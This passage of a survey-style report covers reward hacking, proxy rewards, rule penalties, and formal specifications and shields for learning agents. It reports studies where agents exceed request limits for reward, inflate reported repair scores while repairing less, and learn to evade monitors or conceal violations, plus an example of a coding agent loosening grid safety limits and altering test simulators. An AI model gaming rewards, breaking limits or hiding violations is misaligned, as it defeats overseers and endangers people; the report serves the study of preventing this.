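The setting was artificial because the documents were meant to make the model better at cheating. The researchers saw the same spread when they described the cheats in the prompt instead. For high-stakes uses, the worry is that a loophole in one training task could affect behaviour in unrelated situations.

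The tests in that study were faulty because they accepted work that the model had not done. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) shows that training can go wrong even when the reward measures real work accurately. In one task, an agent completes computing jobs partly on its own machine and partly by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but nothing stops the agent from sending more. Each job can be finished within the limit, but an agent that exceeds it can get more done and so earn more reward.

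Shen trained two versions of a small language model. One was rewarded only for work, and the other also lost one point for any run in which it broke a rule. This penalty is large enough to deter the model only if breaking the rule gains it less than one point. The table gives the results over 48 attempts in each condition, where a work score of 1 means the model did all the work.

| | Before training | Reward for work | Reward for work, with penalty |
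|---|---|---|---|
| Work done under the limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Runs that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done when extra requests were allowed | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Rewarding the agent for its work made it more capable but less obedient. Its work also improved when extra requests were allowed, so it had gained real skill. A developer who measured only the quality of the work would have seen steady progress and missed the drop in obedience.

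Even when only a quarter of the training tasks offered a profitable way to break the rules, the agent learned to take it in 97.9% of attempts on this task. In another task, the agent had to repair software and publish a report that it worked. Training raised the reported score close to the maximum, while the amount of actual repair fell.

The penalty helped, and its effect carried over to tasks with different rules. On 32 new tasks whose requirements changed partway through, the agent trained with the penalty finished the work without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained without it. Shen's main experiments used a model with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and it is not known whether the training has the same effect on larger models.

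To apply the penalty, Shen needed a program that could detect every violation from the record of a run. This program amounts to a formal specification of the rules, and the penalty was kept separate from the reward for work and then added to it. Violations became much rarer, but the trained agent still broke the limit in about one run in twelve. An organisation that needs the limit to hold every time would have to enforce it outside the model, for example by having the service refuse extra requests.

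### Why correct answers are hard to reward in medicine and finance

Treatment and investment decisions are rarely as easy to check as code or arithmetic. A unit test gives its result in seconds, the result depends only on the program, and nobody disputes that 15 × 20 is 300.

The results of a treatment can arrive too late to be a practical reward. Steroid tablets can relieve a patient's joint pain within days, but years of use can weaken the bones. If developers reward a model for how patients feel after a month, it will learn to recommend steroids too often. Waiting for the bone scans would delay training by years.

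A recorded outcome may also have causes other than the decision being rewarded. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death among severely ill patients from 40% to 30%, and doctors give it to 100 of them. Another 100 severely ill patients go without it, as do 900 mildly ill patients, of whom 5% die. The recorded death rate is then 30% with the drug and 8.5% without it. A reward for survival that ignored how ill the patients were would teach the model to withhold a drug that saves lives. In finance, the other cause may be luck. Among 1,000 trading strategies with no skill, each with an even chance of beating the market in a given year, about 31 will beat it five years in a row, and a search for the highest past profit will select them.

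People sometimes disagree about what the correct answer is. A cancer treatment might add three months of life but cause constant nausea, and two patients with the same disease can reasonably make different choices about it. An investment that suits a young saver may be reckless for someone about to retire.

Developers can fall back on questions with answer keys, such as medical exams, or on experts' past decisions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* lists FinQA, a set of questions about the earnings reports of large American companies, annotated by finance experts. A reward based on FinQA can check whether a model found the right figures and calculated correctly, but not whether the company's shares are worth buying. A reward for matching doctors' past decisions also rewards the model for repeating their mistakes.

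## Why does optimising an imperfect reward go wrong, and when is the result catastrophic?

Designers usually choose a proxy reward because it matches what they want in the situations they picture. Training then looks for whatever scores highest, and that often lies outside those situations, where nothing keeps the proxy in line with the true reward. (The true reward is a formula, usually one that nobody can write down, that would score exactly what people want.)

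Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) show this in *Correlated Proxies* with a traffic simulator where a few automated cars share a highway with human drivers. The true reward is higher when everybody's commute is shorter, and the proxy is average speed. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving, but a policy trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moved freely and the average speed rose, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

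They found the same pattern in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the policy sets insulin doses. The true reward reflects the patient's health, but the proxy puts more weight on reducing insulin costs. The trained policy scored well on cost but did far worse for patients than the dosing policy it started from.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could ever be immune to this. They call two rewards hackable if the rewards put some pair of policies in opposite orders. If J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards, this means that for some policies π and π′,

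J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and a better score on the proxy can never come with a worse true result.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the proxy and the owner's true reward form an unhackable pair, provided the robot follows a fixed plan.

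Even this second proxy is hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads, while another always cleans just the kitchen. The proxy values them at 0.5 and 0, but they are worth 0.5 and 1 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every proxy is hackable. The argument is simplest for a robot that can pick a policy at random at the start of a run. If two rewards are unhackable, some policy must be best under both and some policy worst under both. The robot can match any score in between by mixing these two policies in different proportions. Suppose another policy scores the same as a 30% mixture (the best policy 30% of the time, the worst otherwise) on the proxy and a 70% mixture on the true reward. A 50% mixture then beats it on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward, so the pair is hackable. The pair is unhackable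 only if the two percentages agree for every policy, which means the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

The only other unhackable pairs are trivial, with one reward giving every policy the same score. The result holds even when we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. For a finite set of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

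This result is weaker than it may sound, because two rewards are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to find it. For example, an agent trained to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, which would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. That possibility makes the proxy hackable, but it is no reason to worry about the dishwashing agent. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. In earlier experiments they cite, optimising a flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

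The theorem implies that if a learner can choose any policy, designers can't show that it is safe just because its proxy roughly resembles the true reward. Early results can also mislead designers, because the true reward sometimes rises along with the proxy for much of training and then suddenly collapses. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating the finished policy before anyone uses it.

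### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues set a weaker condition for a proxy, which only has to correlate with the true reward (r > 0) across the situations and actions that arise under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They say reward hacking has occurred when the trained policy earns less true reward than the base policy, because the designer would have done better to keep the base policy.

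Their remedy is to penalise the new policy for departing from the base policy. For each combination of state and action, they compare how often the two policies produce it. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. For example, a policy that keeps to one half of ordinary behaviour, in the usual proportions, has a χ² of 1, and a policy that keeps to one fifth of it has a χ² of 4. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, their theorem says

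gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy gains 1 on the proxy. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower limit falls to −0.25, so the new policy might be worse than the base policy. The theorem does not cover a policy that does things the base policy never does.

They tested the penalty in several simulators. In one, a policy sets lockdown rules during a pandemic, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher (less negative) is better.

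| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, with the penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In traffic and glucose control, the result was disastrous without the penalty, but adding it achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the penalty also prevented the harm but achieved only about 11% of that improvement.

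The choice of penalty matters. Developers of language models commonly penalise a policy for choosing different actions from the base policy, without considering where those actions lead. With this kind of penalty, the glucose policy did slightly worse than the base policy. Giving a little less insulin each time is a small change to each action, but over many doses it can move a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

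These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by checking which setting earned the most true reward. A hospital or carmaker could not do that, since it would not have the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) avoid this in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* by training the policy against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. In five environments, their policies had better worst-case results than policies trained with the earlier method.

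Designers still have to guess the correlation. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result; the chosen correlation ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Their guarantee also covers only situations that arise under the base policy, since the true reward elsewhere could be arbitrarily bad. They excluded runs that reached other situations from the worst-case figures and reported separately how often this happened. Both methods are therefore best suited to uses where existing practice is acceptable and a modest improvement is worth having.

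### How much information a safe reward needs

An AI system can do worse than existing practice without causing a catastrophe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* sets out conditions under which a very capable agent will cause one unless its reward contains an enormous amount of information about what people want.

In the paper's model, an outcome is everything that happens as a result of the agent's policy. The true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a proxy reward before the agent has learned about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment behaves and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are "consequentialist", meaning that they depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about.

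The model has two reference points for the agent's average result. One is the best average result of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the world or of people's wishes. For example, a robot with an untrained network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the average result when a very capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to people's wishes. Such an agent might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary formula. According to the paper, the value of this would probably be close to zero, far below that of the robot on the floor. The safety threshold lies between these two points, and an average result below it counts as catastrophic.

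The remaining quantity, attainability, is the highest probability with which any policy could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments the agent might face. A complete history of the next ten years has a tiny attainability because most such histories depend on events that no agent controls.

Theorem 1 then gives a lower limit on the information that a safe proxy must carry about the true reward:

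bits ≥ (1/a) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

Here V is the safety threshold and a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The baseline b is the average result of maximising an unrelated reward, plus half a standard deviation. Suppose V is 0.5, b is 0.01 and a is one in a million. The bracket is then 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits. Multiplying by a million gives about 2.33 million bits, or 290 kilobytes.

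A simplified case shows where the multiplication comes from. Suppose every outcome is either safe (1) or unsafe (0), 1% are safe, and the outcomes are sorted into a million groups, only one of which the environment makes attainable. The agent learns which one, but the designer had to write the reward without knowing. The agent then chooses the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. For this to be safe half the time, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in about half the groups, whereas a random proxy would do so in 1%. That takes at least 2.33 bits of information per group on average, and because the groups are unrelated, information about one doesn't help with another.

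The result depends mostly on attainability. Cutting the baseline from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the bracket only from 2.33 to 5.64, but cutting attainability a thousandfold raises the result a thousandfold. 290 kilobytes is about the size of a small photograph, so the amount of data is no obstacle in itself. A person's choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which a large company could collect. If attainability were one in a trillion, the designer would need about 280 comparisons from every person on Earth.

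The paper's example is a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. A designer who foresaw this could easily rule it out, but there may be too many such possibilities to list. According to the paper's illustrative figures, specifying one outcome for this agent might take terabytes, and a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

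### Whether the assumptions hold

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Human preferences are much more regular than that. Someone who objects to a robot hitting a child at the gate will also object if it happens at the door, so nobody needs to supply a separate bit for each location.

The paper responds with a second theorem, which groups outcomes into clusters whose members all have the same value. The formula stays the same, but attainability now means reaching at least one outcome in the cluster. The paper argues that this may change little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If this is true of all the outcomes in a cluster, and the environment has no randomness, the number of bits does not fall at all.

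Other clusters behave differently. "The parcel arrives and nobody is hurt" covers a huge number of histories, and in almost any environment a capable robot could bring about at least one of them. With an attainability of 0.9, the bound drops from 2.33 million bits to about 2.6 bits. Whether the theorem is alarming therefore depends largely on whether the things people care about form a few broad clusters or a vast number of narrow, unrelated ones. Broad clusters seem more plausible for a parcel robot, but it is much harder to tell for an agent with influence over a whole economy.

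The theorem also assumes an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible policy. Current training falls well short of this, but a system can cause serious harm without extraordinary ability, as the simulated diabetes patients show. The model also assumes that simple or random behaviour is safe, which is reasonable for an untrained robot on the floor but wrong for a car at motorway speed or an insulin pump. Incompetence can also kill people in those settings, and the theorem doesn't cover that danger.

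Finally, the objective is fixed before the agent learns about the world. In practice, designers can watch the agent and correct the reward, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The paper suggests both as ways to reduce the burden, but leaves open when they would be enough, and whether a system that stops learning before release, as many do, would keep acting as if it were maximising its reward.

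### Why limited optimisation can help

The paper's third theorem, "Goldilocks' Law", concerns an agent that optimises only weakly. The agent starts from a spread of harmless, uninformed policies and is penalised for moving away from them. The optimisation pressure is a number, λ, and a higher λ puts more weight on the proxy and less on staying close to the starting policies. According to the theorem, if the uninformed policies are not all equally good, some proxy and some value of λ will produce a better result than those policies, however few bits of information the designer can supply.

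Suppose an agent has 10,000 plans, all equally likely at first. Half are good, with a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 1. Another 4,999 are useless and score 0 on both. The last plan exploits the proxy, with a proxy score of 10 and a true value of −1. Under the paper's rule, each plan's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of λ times its proxy score.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of the harmful plan | Average true value |
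|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 54% | −0.21 |
| 2 | over 99.9% | −1.00 |

A little optimisation helps because the proxy scores 9,999 of the plans correctly, but more optimisation selects the one plan it scores wrongly. Developers limit optimisation for the same reason when they keep a language model close to its earlier version or stop training early.

The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and λ exist, not how to find them. In the example, λ = 0.5 is better than no optimisation and λ = 1 is much worse, but a designer who saw only proxy scores would choose λ = 1. Weak optimisation also loses some of the benefit that made the system attractive, as in the pandemic simulator.

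### What follows for formal objectives

Theorem 1 still applies when the objective is written in formal language. A specification used as the whole objective, so that an outcome scores 1 if it satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise, is still a proxy reward that judges outcomes. A ten-page specification with 3,000 characters per page holds at most 240,000 bits at eight bits per character, about a tenth of what the earlier example requires. A reward model built on a language model might do better because the language model's training text holds far more information about what people want, but nobody can easily check what the model learned from that text.

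Given the theorem, advocates of formal methods have little reason to pursue a perfect total score and better reason to limit what a system may do and how capable it is. For example, designers can cap the amount of insulin a pump delivers in an hour without ranking every possible future, and they can enforce that cap as a hard constraint, whatever the reward. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that constraints shift the difficulty to choosing the right ones. An upper limit on the dose would not have stopped their diabetes policy from giving too little insulin, which it had an incentive to do.

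People who would accept a system without a formal guarantee can also use this work. Theorem 1 does not apply to a system that stays close to proven practice, optimises gently and receives regular corrections. Those people would still need evidence that the system stays close to proven practice, and the proxy score can't provide it.

### When breaking a rule pays

Designers often put a rule into the reward as a penalty for each violation that a monitor detects. Economists have long studied the same arrangement in law enforcement. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, take their starting point from Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime: a penalty deters misconduct when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. For a system that maximises expected reward, breaking the rule therefore pays when

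gain > probability of detection × penalty

Suppose a system gains 5 points each time it breaks a rule, and a monitor catches one violation in ten. A penalty of 40 points subtracts an average of 4 points per violation, so the system still scores higher by breaking the rule. A penalty of 60 subtracts an average of 6, so the system scores higher by obeying. But if it learns to hide half of the violations the monitor used to catch, the average penalty falls to 3 points and breaking the rule again gives the higher score.

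Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that more training can make an AI agent less safe because the agent gets better at evading the monitor. The agent may also learn to obey rules only in situations that resemble safety training. Better monitoring makes detection more likely, but the agent still gains from any violation that goes undetected.

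Shen's experiment with a one-point penalty showed that penalties can sharply reduce violations, but a larger penalty may not help further because its size has little effect in some training methods. *TAP* (2026) examines GRPO, a common method for training language models, which compares several attempts at the same task. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight attempts earn 1 point and the eighth breaks a rule, the eighth gets an adjusted score of about −2.65 whether the penalty is 10 points or 1,000.

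When no attempt in a group causes a violation, none is penalised. In those groups, an agent that acts at once scores slightly better than one that first checks whether the action is safe, so training discourages checking. Even with larger penalties, most episodes in risky settings ended in a violation. Where violations did become rarer, the agents still did not check more often. *TAP* proposes comparing policies during training in a way that gives more weight to the harmful outcomes an average can hide.

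## How is an objective written so that it can be checked, and what can then be proved?

To keep a rule separate from the reward, designers need a language in which a program can decide whether a run obeyed the rule. For requirements that extend over time, they mostly use temporal logic. Suppose a warehouse robot must always stay more than 1 metre from people and must eventually reach the loading dock. If d is the distance in metres to the nearest person, the requirement reads

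G (d > 1) ∧ F dock

G ("globally") means always, F ("finally") means eventually, and ∧ means "and". The proposition "dock" is true when the robot is at the dock and false otherwise.

The order of the operators matters. G F dock requires the robot to keep returning to the dock for as long as it runs, while F G dock requires it to reach the dock at some point and then stay there. The operator U ("until") joins two conditions. For example, (d > 1) U dock requires the robot to reach the dock and to keep its distance from people until it does, but doesn't restrict that distance afterward.

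These operators belong to linear temporal logic (LTL). A later language, signal temporal logic (STL), adds measured quantities such as d and time limits. In STL, F[0,120] dock means the robot reaches the dock within 120 seconds.

### The robustness score

STL also has a robustness score, which measures by how much a run meets or breaks a formula. A positive score means that the run meets it and a negative score that it doesn't. So, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*, give rules that build the score up from the parts of the formula:

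| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| d > 1 | d − 1 |
| not A | minus the score of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
| always A | the smallest score of A during the run |
| eventually A | the largest score of A during the run |

Suppose the robot measures distances of 3.0, 1.8, 1.2 and 2.5 metres during a run. Subtracting 1 from each gives 2.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 1.5, and the robustness score for "always more than 1 metre" is the smallest of these, +0.2. On another run the distances are 5, 5, 0.9 and 5 metres, so the score is −0.1. The second run has a higher average distance (3.98 metres against 2.13), and a reward that added up distances would rank it higher. Its robustness score is lower because larger distances at other moments can't make up for the one at 0.9 metres.

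For the other half of the requirement, suppose "dock" means being within half a metre of the dock, and the first run ends 0.2 metres away. That part scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the whole formula scores 0.2, the smaller of the two parts' scores. Both scores are in metres. If one were in seconds, which score was smaller would depend on the choice of units, so designers have to scale the parts sensibly.

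Training a policy to maximize its average score can favor one that usually breaks the rule. Suppose one policy scores +0.1 on every run, while another scores +3 on 40% of runs and −0.5 on the other 60%. The second has the higher average, 0.9, but breaks the rule on the 60% of runs where its score is negative. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, therefore train to maximize the probability of meeting the formula and use the average score only as an additional measurement.

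### From a formula to a reward

If engineers have an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings, software can sometimes compute a controller from the formula without any learning. Often they don't have such a model, so they have to turn the formula into a reward.

Unlike a formula, the reward for a single step usually can't depend on the whole run. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that has to pick up a box and then deliver it. The robot's position at the delivery point doesn't show whether it collected the box first.

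The usual solution is to translate the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states when certain events happen. The automaton for this task has three states, "not collected", "collected" and "delivered". A rule about keeping away from people adds a fourth, "failed", which the automaton can enter but never leave. The learner then receives the automaton's state along with the robot's position. With 1,000 positions and four automaton states, there are 4,000 combinations, and each contains all the history needed to calculate the reward. Standard learning algorithms can treat these combinations like any other states.

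A reward machine is an automaton that gives rewards when it changes state. The simplest version gives a reward of 1 for delivery and nothing for anything else. To help an untrained robot, designers can add a reward for progress, such as 0.2 for collecting the box. The robot can earn this reward only once, unlike the gate bonus that a parcel robot could earn repeatedly, because the automaton has no transition from "collected" back to "not collected".

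A reward for progress can still change which policy is best. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for collecting a box and another 1 for delivering it, and can choose between two boxes. It can always collect the first but delivers it only half the time, for an expected reward of 1.5. It collects the second 70% of the time and then always delivers it, for an expected reward of 1.4. Choosing the first box maximises expected reward, although the second is more likely to be delivered. Designers can avoid this by giving each automaton state a potential and using potential-based shaping.

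Someone also has to connect the events to the robot's sensors and databases. Olivieri and colleagues let the designer write these conditions as arithmetic inside the formula, for example that the robot is within a certain radius of an object whose code is H123 and whose weight is below 10. A general-purpose solver evaluates the conditions, so nobody has to write a separate program for each one. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, note that automatic translation tends to produce large automata in which people can no longer recognise the task. They build small reward machines by hand and use STL formulas as the events that trigger them.

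Bozkurt and colleagues prove that any policy whose expected total reward is exactly 1, the maximum their reward machine gives, meets the formula with probability 1. They tested the reward machine on five simulated systems, from a cart that balances a pole to a robotic hand. A position signal had to go above 3 and later below −3 without ever leaving the range from −6 to 6. The trained policies soon did this on every test run. In a harder version, the signal also had to return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit to either side, and the policies succeeded on all or nearly all runs. Policies that were given a record of past positions and rewarded with the robustness score did much worse on the harder version.

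The theorem requires a return of exactly 1, which test runs can't establish. Each evaluation used 100 runs, and even if all of them succeeded, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

### When a correct specification is too hard to learn

A formula can describe the task correctly and still give a learner too little guidance. In *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) built AutoSpec to repair such formulas. It splits a task into stages, each of which requires the robot to reach one region while avoiding others, and trains a policy for each stage. If a stage fails too often, AutoSpec analyzes the recorded attempts and tries four kinds of repair. It can shrink a target region or enlarge a forbidden one, add a waypoint, narrow the set of starting positions, or find a route through another region.

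Ambadkar and colleagues prove that each of the four repairs makes the formula stricter or leaves its meaning unchanged, so any run that meets the new formula also meets the old one. The table shows how often the robot completed the task in simulated buildings, each designed to have one fault.

| Fault | Repair | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal region is a trap | Shrink the goal region | 15% | 85% |
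| The shortest route uses a dangerous narrow passage | Enlarge the forbidden region | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long to learn in one piece | Add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| The goal can't be reached from some starting positions | Narrow the starting region | 40% | 80% |

The last repair doesn't help a robot that has to start from one of the excluded positions.

In a building with 100 rooms and a route of four stages, AutoSpec raised the success rate from almost 0% to about 60%. When the walls and targets were placed at random, it succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the same learning algorithm without repairs. Even small failure rates add up over a long task, because the success rates of the stages multiply. Four stages that each succeed 88% of the time give an overall success rate of 0.88⁴, or about 60%.

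AutoSpec also depends on the learning algorithm it works with. A second algorithm spread its attempts over all the stages at once and never completed the later ones, so AutoSpec had no successful attempts to learn from and couldn't repair anything. The link between the new and old formulas is proved, but a robot may still complete its task only 60% of the time.

### Three ways to forbid an action

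Suppose the warehouse robot earns 20 points for a run along the main aisle, where it never comes near anyone. A shortcut past the packing tables is quicker and earns 23, but on 5% of runs it brings the robot within a metre of a person. The designer wants to prevent these close approaches.

With a penalty of 40 points per violation, the shortcut is worth 23 − 0.05 × 40 = 21 points, so the robot still takes it. The robot avoids the shortcut only if the penalty exceeds 60 points.

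Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, use a harsher scheme. Once the agent breaks a safety rule, it receives a fixed reward of zero or less at every remaining step, so it can't make up for the violation later in that run, though it still can on other runs. Even if a run with a violation earned nothing, the shortcut would average 0.95 × 23 = 21.85, which is more than 20.

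Constrained learning expresses the rule as a limit separate from the reward. The learner looks for the highest expected return among policies whose expected number of violations does not exceed that limit. Suppose the limit is 0.01 violations per run. A policy that takes the shortcut on a random fifth of its runs has 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 expected violations and an average return of 20.6. It has a higher average return than a policy that never takes the shortcut, so the learner will prefer it, and the best policy will use all the violations the limit allows.

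A shield sits between the policy and the motors and checks each action before the robot carries it out. The robot may still enter the shortcut, but it has to wait or turn back when someone is too close.

| Method | Use of the shortcut | Violations in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Every run | 500 |
| Penalty of 40 | Every run | 500 |
| Penalty of 80 | Never | 0 |
| Limit of 0.01 expected violations | One run in five | 100 |
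| Shield | When nobody is too close | 0, if its model is right |

The larger penalty works in this example only because the designer knows exactly how often the shortcut leads to a violation. Designers could also set the limit at zero, but the learner would still have to discover which actions cause violations, usually by trying them. According to *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, 2026), methods of this kind scale well to complicated systems but allow many violations during training.

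### How a shield works

Suppose that at each step the robot can roll forward 1 metre, wait, or back away 1 metre. In the environment model, a person moves at most half a metre in that time. If someone is standing 2.4 metres ahead and the policy selects rolling forward, the shield calculates the distance left in the worst case, in which the person walks towards the robot, as 2.4 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.9 metres. This would break the rule, so the shield blocks the action. Waiting leaves at least 1.9 metres, so the robot waits instead.

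Looking one step ahead isn't enough. If the robot drives into a dead-end aisle while a worker stands 5 metres behind it, none of its next actions breaks the rule. But the worker can keep walking towards it until it has nowhere left to go. To prevent this, designers compute a set of safe states in advance:

1. Start with every state in which the robot is more than 1 metre from people.
2. Remove any state from which every action could lead outside the set, given the worst movement that the model allows.
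3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

On open floor, no states are removed, because backing away gains 1 metre and loses at most half a metre. In the aisle, the first round removes states with the robot against the end wall and a person within 1.5 metres. The next round removes those with a person within 2 metres, and later rounds continue outwards. The resulting shield stops the robot from entering the aisle whenever someone is near enough to trap it.

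From every state in the final set, at least one action keeps the robot in the set whatever the person does, and the shield permits only such actions. A robot that starts in the set therefore stays in it and never comes within a metre of anyone. This proof doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds even if the network is badly trained or later retrained.

The guarantee holds only if the person moves no faster than the model allows, the wheels don't slip, and the distance reading is right. If the sensor reads 2.6 metres when the true distance is 2.4, the shield calculates a worst-case distance of 1.1 metres and lets the robot roll forward. The real worst case is 0.9 metres, so the 20-centimetre error is enough to break the guarantee. Designers can add a safety margin, but to set it they need to know the largest error the sensor can make.

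Finding the safe set also takes a lot of computation. A robot arm with six joints has at least twelve variables, a position and a speed for each joint. Dividing each of the twelve into 100 intervals gives 10²⁴ states. Ambadkar's newer shields avoid this by learning a simpler, linear model of the system from data. At each step, they solve a small optimisation problem to find the safe action closest to the one the policy chose. One of them adds a safety margin based on how wrong the learned model appears to be. Ambadkar reports that this shield significantly reduces violations, which is weaker than preventing them all, and the error bound can itself be wrong because it is estimated from data.

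A robot can stay safe without reaching its goal. So and colleagues flew a small drone with a policy that was unsafe by itself. A filter that enforced only the safety rule kept the drone safe but did not get it to complete its specification, whereas a filter for the whole formula did both. "Eventually" is harder to enforce than "always" because a robot can keep putting off the goal. In their example with two positions, a policy can choose an action at every step that keeps the goal reachable, yet never reach it. They add a countdown that forces the policy to finish in time. Their proofs assume that the current state and action exactly determine the next state, so they do not cover disturbances such as gusts of wind.

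### What rewards can't express

Some requirements can't be expressed by any reward that scores one step at a time. Suppose the warehouse has two junctions, and to be predictable the robot must go left at both or right at both. Let l₁ and r₁ be the rewards for going left and right at the first junction, and l₂ and r₂ those at the second. The acceptable plans earn l₁ + l₂ and r₁ + r₂, and the unacceptable ones earn l₁ + r₂ and r₁ + l₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable plans earn more than both unacceptable ones.

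In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that such tasks exist. In one example, a robot on a grid must keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also ran experiments with small random environments and found tasks without a suitable reward under almost every setting they tried. Their efficient algorithm for small, fully known environments either produces a suitable reward or determines that none exists. A later paper, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), gives the exact conditions under which a suitable reward exists for three further kinds of task, including tasks with several objectives or an aversion to risk.

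In the warehouse, the solution is to include the first turn in the robot's state, as an automaton does, so that the reward at the second junction can depend on it. Abel and colleagues also show in the same paper that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A company with two differently arranged warehouses might therefore need a different reward for each, even though the requirement is the same.

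A temporal logic formula is either true or false of each run, so it is a poor fit for an aim such as delivering as many parcels as possible. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective and found that LTL and reward machines can each express tasks that the other can't. None of the 17 was both clearly the most expressive and easy to optimise with current methods.

### What learning can't guarantee

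A formula without a deadline creates a problem that more data can't solve. Suppose the robot can choose between two ways of driving. The first never brings it too close to a person, and the second does so with probability one in a billion at each step. If the robot runs forever, the first always meets the requirement and the second is certain to break it eventually. Yet after a million trial steps of each, there is a 99.9% chance that the robot has seen no difference between them.

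A few billion steps would probably reveal this particular difference, but the probability could instead be one in a trillion. Any number of trials fixed in advance is too small for some environments. So no algorithm can guarantee in general that its policy will be close to the best one for such a formula after a given number of trials.

A time limit removes the difficulty. If the rule covers only the next 1,000 steps, the second way of driving has about a one-in-a-million chance of breaking it, and mistaking it for the first does little harm. This is a good reason to write "within two minutes" or "during an eight-hour shift" instead of "eventually" and "always" in safety-critical uses.

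### What is hard to prove about networks and cameras

Without a shield, a proof has to cover the policy network itself. In a common type of network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and the network's output follows a simple formula for each combination. A small network with two layers of 64 units has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Verifiers calculate bounds that cover many combinations at once, but if the bounds are too loose, they don't establish whether the network is safe. The problem gets harder as networks grow, and those that process camera images or text can have millions or billions of adjustable numbers.

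Ambadkar and colleagues note that even a simple question, such as whether a given policy reaches a region with at least a certain probability, is undecidable for environments complex enough to simulate any computer program. No algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, although particular systems can still be simple enough to verify.

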